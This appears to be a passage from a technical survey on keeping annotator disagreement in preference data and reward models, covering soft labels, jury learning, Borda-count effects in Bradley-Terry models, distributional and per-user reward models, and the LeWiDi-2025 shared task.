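Fleisig and colleagues argue that when a comment may demean a particular group, its members are usually better judges than the majority, because they would suffer most of the harm and are more likely to have relevant experience. A random panel of five will often include no members of the group. In that case, keeping every label does not help, because the project never collected any from them.

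The team trained a model to predict how members of the targeted group would rate a comment from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (very offensive). Using annotators' demographics and survey answers reduced the average error in predicting the group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59. This shows that background helps predict opinions, but not how often the group and the majority disagree or which is right when they do.

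The researchers propose using the predictions to flag comments for further review, but warn against using them in place of recruiting people from the group. One reason is that the model often misidentifies whom a comment is about. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58. Another is that members of a minority group disagree with one another, so a predicted average can hide the views of a smaller minority within the group.

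Deferring to the targeted group also gives no clear answer when a comment sets two groups against each other, for example by accusing one of harming the other. Both groups have a stake and relevant experience, so a developer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

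## Training on disagreement instead of removing it

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 40% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. If a Bradley-Terry reward model trains on everyone's labels, the best-fitting gap between A's reward and B's is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If data cleaning removes the labels for B before training, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. In practice, the gap grows until training ends or a penalty on large rewards stops it. A gap of 3 corresponds to a prediction that about 95% of people prefer A.

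Keeping the dissenting labels doesn't guarantee that the language model will reflect the split. In DPO, the lead is β times the change in the log-odds of answering A instead of B, and a common value of β is 0.1. A lead of 0.41 then raises the log-odds by 4.1, so a model that started out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving A about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would give A about 60% of the time. The methods below keep more information about disagreement, but a developer still has to decide what the finished model should do with it.

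### Soft labels

The simplest alternative to removal is to train on soft labels, the shares of annotators who chose each answer. This requires several labels per item but not a record of who gave them. Training on each annotator's label as a separate example gives the same average loss.

Soft labels from small panels are imprecise training targets. If 10% of a population would call a comment sexist, about 73% of random three-person panels will include none of those people, and the rest will produce a soft label of at least one third. These errors average out over many similar comments, but the target for any one comment may be far off.

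Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models on their Arabic comments in three ways, with majority labels, with soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator. The table shows averages over both models and the three dialects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist", measured against the majority label.

| Training target | Macro-F1 | Average error in the predicted share of "sexist" votes |
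|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.751 | 25.4 points |
| Soft label | 0.751 | 24.3 points |
| Separate output per annotator | 0.755 | 23.5 points |

Predicting the same share for every comment would be off by about 37 points. Keeping the disagreement did not reduce accuracy, but it helped little. The predicted share improved by a statistically clear amount in only four of 16 comparisons.

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. The models had become less confident in general without learning which comments divide people. The best soft-label model identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with at most 0.600 for a simple program based on word counts.

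### Separate outputs and chosen juries

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed a model with a separate output for each annotator. A shared network processes the text, and a small layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. Each label trains only the shared network and the layer for the annotator who gave it. The model can then learn which annotators dissent, information that a soft label doesn't record.

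Predicting each annotator's labels requires annotator identities and many labels per person. The nine annotators in the Arabic study each labelled over 2,000 comments, and the results were still modest. Their predicted labels differed on 21% to 33% of comments, close to the real rate, but often on the wrong comments. Marking every comment as contested would have given a higher F1 on every test set. The design also has no output for annotators who join later.

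Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how individual annotators would judge an item and lets whoever runs the system choose whose judgements count. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of a targeted group would find a comment offensive, and 30% of other people would. On a jury of 12 with two members of the group, the expected number of "offensive" votes is 1.8 + 3.0 = 4.8, so the comment probably stays up. With eight members of the group, it is 7.2 + 1.2 = 8.4, so the comment probably comes down.

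People can at least challenge the choice of jury, unlike the make-up of the crowd that happened to label the data. But the jurors' votes are predictions, which will be poor for groups with few annotators. Fleisig and colleagues' warning against replacing people with predictions applies here too.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

A developer who pools everyone's labels is also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how to combine their opinions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proves that if all pairs of answers appear equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

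Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The best-fitting rewards put B about 0.3 above A, which amounts to predicting that 58% of people prefer B.

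Majority voting before training would change the winner from B to A. A beats both B and C by majority, so a model trained on the majority labels ranks A first, even though 40 people consider it the worst of the three. With the uncleaned data, B comes first, which some people would call a fair compromise because nobody ranks it last. However, B leads only because the data include comparisons with C, and without them A would come first.

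Borda counts also reward dishonesty. If the 60 supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A wins. They could give the same false labels every time, so asking them the same question twice would not expose them.

Comparisons also do not record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If including this information makes the answer one point worse for 80% of users and twenty points better for the other 20%, the average effect is a gain of 3.2 points. But four in five comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers without it.

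The paper proves that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Ratings can reveal it if people use the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that following the strongest feelings could be dangerous. They also show that when hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way, the ranking normally matches the average. The Borda problem is therefore most serious on items where some answers divide people much more than others.

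### Predicting a spread of rewards

Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. It can train on ordinary preference pairs, without annotator identities or repeated labels. Zhang and colleagues' bell-curve model for divided pairs is of the same type.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this method on Anthropic-HH, where one set of annotators chose the more helpful answer and another the less harmful one. They calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between answers, with the rest coming from the spread of possible rewards for each answer. When that spread was modelled as a bell curve, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The method detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels showing which instruction each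 annotator had followed.

The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested each reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often the model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
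| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, scored near its lowest value | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers also changed how they scored it. Scoring an answer by the lowest values in its predicted distribution nearly gives a veto to anyone who strongly dislikes it. That suits requests for dangerous instructions, but it might also suppress every frank answer about religion. The hidden difference in this test was an instruction from the developer, so the result provides little evidence about differences in people's values.

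Preference pairs alone don't determine how wide the ranges are. A 60/40 split fits a lead of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as a lead of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two extra labels per answer can determine the widths. The labels record whether the answer meets a low quality threshold and whether it meets a high one.

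Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer has a 90% chance of clearing the low one and a 30% chance of clearing the high one. On a bell curve, the low bar is then 1.28 standard deviations below the average and the high bar is 0.52 above it. The bars are 1 apart, which is about 1.8 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.55 and the average is 0.71. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But its extra labels came from other reward models and language models, so they may not reflect how much people differ.

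Several reward models can also represent a split by disagreeing in the same proportion as the annotators. For the 60/40 pair, three of five models would score A higher. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a fairly small set of models can approximately match the annotators' splits, and that halving the permitted error takes about twice as many models. The proof shows that a suitable set exists, but training might not find it.

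### Simulated annotators

Most existing preference datasets have one label per pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to add the missing disagreement by having Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times. They turned the votes into a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly, and used the loss

$$-\ln \text{logistic}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

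When the simulated annotators agree, the chosen answer needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. This adjustment is a form of regularisation.

For the test, three people estimated how ten people would divide on each of 150 pairs from six datasets. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with one correct answer, it hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.472 to 0.658, and the correlation fell on two of the six datasets. These per-dataset figures are very uncertain because each is based on only 25 pairs.

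The method depends on a language model being unsure about the same pairs that divide people, and the Arabic study gives reason to doubt that it is. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist, its answers were little or no better than the word-count program's at picking out contested comments. A mistaken margin also distorts training. If people split 60/40 but all ten simulated votes agree, the best-fitting lead rises from 0.41 to about 0.73.

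### Training for the worst-off group

All the methods described so far can produce a model that serves most people well and a minority badly. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that Xu and colleagues describe, trains the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. In this invented example, two groups have the following rewards for two answers.

| Answer | Group 1 (60% of people) | Group 2 (40%) | Average | Lowest |
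|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 4 |

Maximising the average picks A, while maximising the lowest reward picks B. Group size doesn't affect the second rule, so B would still win if group 2 were 1% of the population. This protects small minorities, but it would also give great influence to 30 forum members who agreed to vote together, if the developer counted them as a group.

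The method requires known groups and rewards that are comparable across them. Preference pairs don't make rewards comparable, because a Bradley-Terry model only determines the differences between rewards. Adding 3 to both of group 2's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged, but the lowest rewards would then be 5 for A and 4 for B, so the method would choose A.

Xu and colleagues suggest measuring how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model trained for it alone. In the table, group 2 loses 4 points under A, and adding the same number to all of its rewards doesn't change that loss. The measure still assumes that a point is worth as much to one group as to another.

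### The 2025 shared task

The largest recent comparison of methods that keep disagreement is a competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) reports its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's own label. The table gives errors on the second task for the three leading systems and a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. For the irony and inference datasets, the error is the share of wrong labels. The other two datasets use rating scales, so their error is the average distance from the annotator's rating as a fraction of the scale.

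| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL and DeMeVa gave a large language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels and prompted it to predict the next one. Twinhter trained a smaller model on pairs of a text and an annotator. All three derived the distribution of labels from their predictions for individual annotators, and they took the top three places on both tasks. Modelling annotators individually therefore seems a good way to predict how a group will split, at least when their earlier labels are available.

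Performance varied greatly between datasets. The paraphrase and inference data had the same four annotators throughout, and the leading systems used the reasons these annotators wrote for their labels. Few preference datasets contain anything like that. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only Opt-ICL was significantly better than the baseline, by less than three percentage points.

Opt-ICL's team found that an annotator's earlier labels improved predictions a lot and that demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, got better predictions by including nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well any system predicts labels from new annotators.

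The inference dataset was VariErr, whose annotators later reviewed their work and rejected their own reasons for about 15% of the labels. The organisers used only the labels from before that review, so a system could earn credit for predicting an annotator's mistake and lose credit for predicting the label the annotator would have chosen on reflection.

### Reward models for individual PRISM users

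PRISM, which has roughly 1,500 participants, is one of the few preference datasets that record who gave each rating. Participants chose their own topics, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, so two people seldom judged the same pair of responses. This makes it hard to separate differences in taste from differences in topic.

Some of the variation is in how people use the rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a slope and an offset for each person to convert a shared model's rewards into her ratings. Because a fit to a few ratings is unreliable, the method pulls it towards the average:

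$$\text{slope used} = \omega \times \text{own slope} + (1-\omega) \times \text{average slope}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of slopes between people and $V$ is the uncertainty in this person's slope. If $\tau^2$ is 4 and $V$ is 12, then $\omega$ is 0.25. With an average slope of 6, someone whose own slope is 10 then gets a slope of 7.

Across 1,394 people, the typical error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points out of 100 with one conversion for everybody, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person and 23.3 with the adjusted fits. Accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred stayed at 68.3%, because converting a scale with a positive slope never changes which answer scores higher. The method mostly accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others. Raj also found that demographics could not replace individual data. Of six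 characteristics, only gender was clearly related to the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variance.

Predicting which answer a particular person prefers is harder. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that includes 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22 preference pairs each. In their own method, a language model guesses why a user made her choices, keeps the guesses that help predict her other choices, and writes a short description of her. The table gives accuracy on PRISM with Llama 3.1 8B, with margins of error between 1.2 and 1.8 points.

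| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Language model with no information about the user | 52.8% |
| Language model given the user's demographics | 54.1% |
| Language model given SynthesizeMe's description and examples | 55.2% |
| PAL, which treats each user as a mixture of typical users | 54.2% |
| GPO, which learns from a few of the user's choices | 56.5% |
| VPL, which learns a numerical summary of each user | 58.2% |

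Guessing would give 50%. Ryan and colleagues made the benchmark hard by keeping only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. They also excluded close calls by removing pairs that the user had rated less than ten points apart. A score of 100% isn't realistic either. If people repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as in the small study mentioned earlier, a perfect model of their preferences would match about 80% of their labels.

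In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to make better use of a few labels by learning a small set of reward functions from everyone and giving each user their own weights for those functions. For example, one function might favour short answers and another warm ones, and a user could weight them 0.8 and 0.2. For a new user, the system learns only the weights. But the weights cannot be negative, so the method cannot represent someone who dislikes what all the shared functions favour. A rare opinion may also never get a function of its own.

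Some results reported for PRISM are not based on its participants' choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate 1,500 users with traits from the PRISM survey and to generate their preferences.

### Costs

Keeping disagreement is expensive mainly because it takes more labels. A budget of 30,000 labels covers 30,000 pairs with one label each, 10,000 pairs with three, or 1,000 pairs with thirty. Single labels are enough to learn an average reward, since their noise averages out across similar pairs. Finding out which pairs divide people takes more annotators per pair, so the dataset covers fewer topics.

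Methods that model individuals are limited instead by how little most people label. With PRISM's median of 22 pairs per person, an estimate of how often someone prefers the longer answer has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. In the same benchmark, the median for Chatbot Arena, a set of conversations where users chose between two chatbots, was seven pairs, even after Ryan and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than five.

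Annotator identities also raise privacy questions. Removing names does not fully solve them, as Fleisig and colleagues' data showed, and a model of an annotator can reveal more than her labels do. A slope and an offset disclose little, but a model trained on her labels for 2,000 comments about women may also predict her views on religion or divorce, which she never agreed to share. Annotators should at least know that a developer plans to model them individually.

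A chatbot that has learned several views still has to produce one answer. It can describe the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adopt the view the user asks for (steerable pluralism), or give different answers in proportion to how many people hold each view (distributional pluralism). For the pet question, describing the range would mean giving the case against smacking along with the view of people like Dana. Answering in proportion would mean refusing three users in four and giving the fourth a list of methods, which seems hard to defend to any of them. Xu and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a language model combined people's written opinions into a group statement, which helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues.

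### Removing verified errors first

None of these methods requires a developer to keep misclicks. In the earlier example with a 20% error rate, 60% of labels favoured A but about 67% of people preferred it.

| What the developer removes | Best-fitting lead for A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 |
| Only the errors | 0.69 |
| All labels for B | No limit |

Removing errors should therefore make the reward model somewhat more decisive, although the third of people who really prefer B will still limit A's lead. If nobody can check every label, robust DPO can make the same correction on average, provided its flip rate is set to the 20% estimated from repeated questions, not the 40% who chose B.

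There is little direct evidence on how well this works. The Arabic study came close to testing it. Its annotators took hidden tests and labelled some items twice before the researchers compared training methods, but they all did well enough to stay, so the study couldn't measure the effect of removing anyone. The *EVADE* experiments did remove labels from VariErr, but a language model had decided which ones were errors.

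VariErr would allow a small test of the whole sequence. Researchers could train one model on all 878 original labels, another on the 749 that remained after the annotators' own review, and a third on 749 picked at random. Comparing the models' predictions with the separate 100-person panels in ChaosNLI would show whether removing verified errors helps, without using the cleaned labels as the standard.
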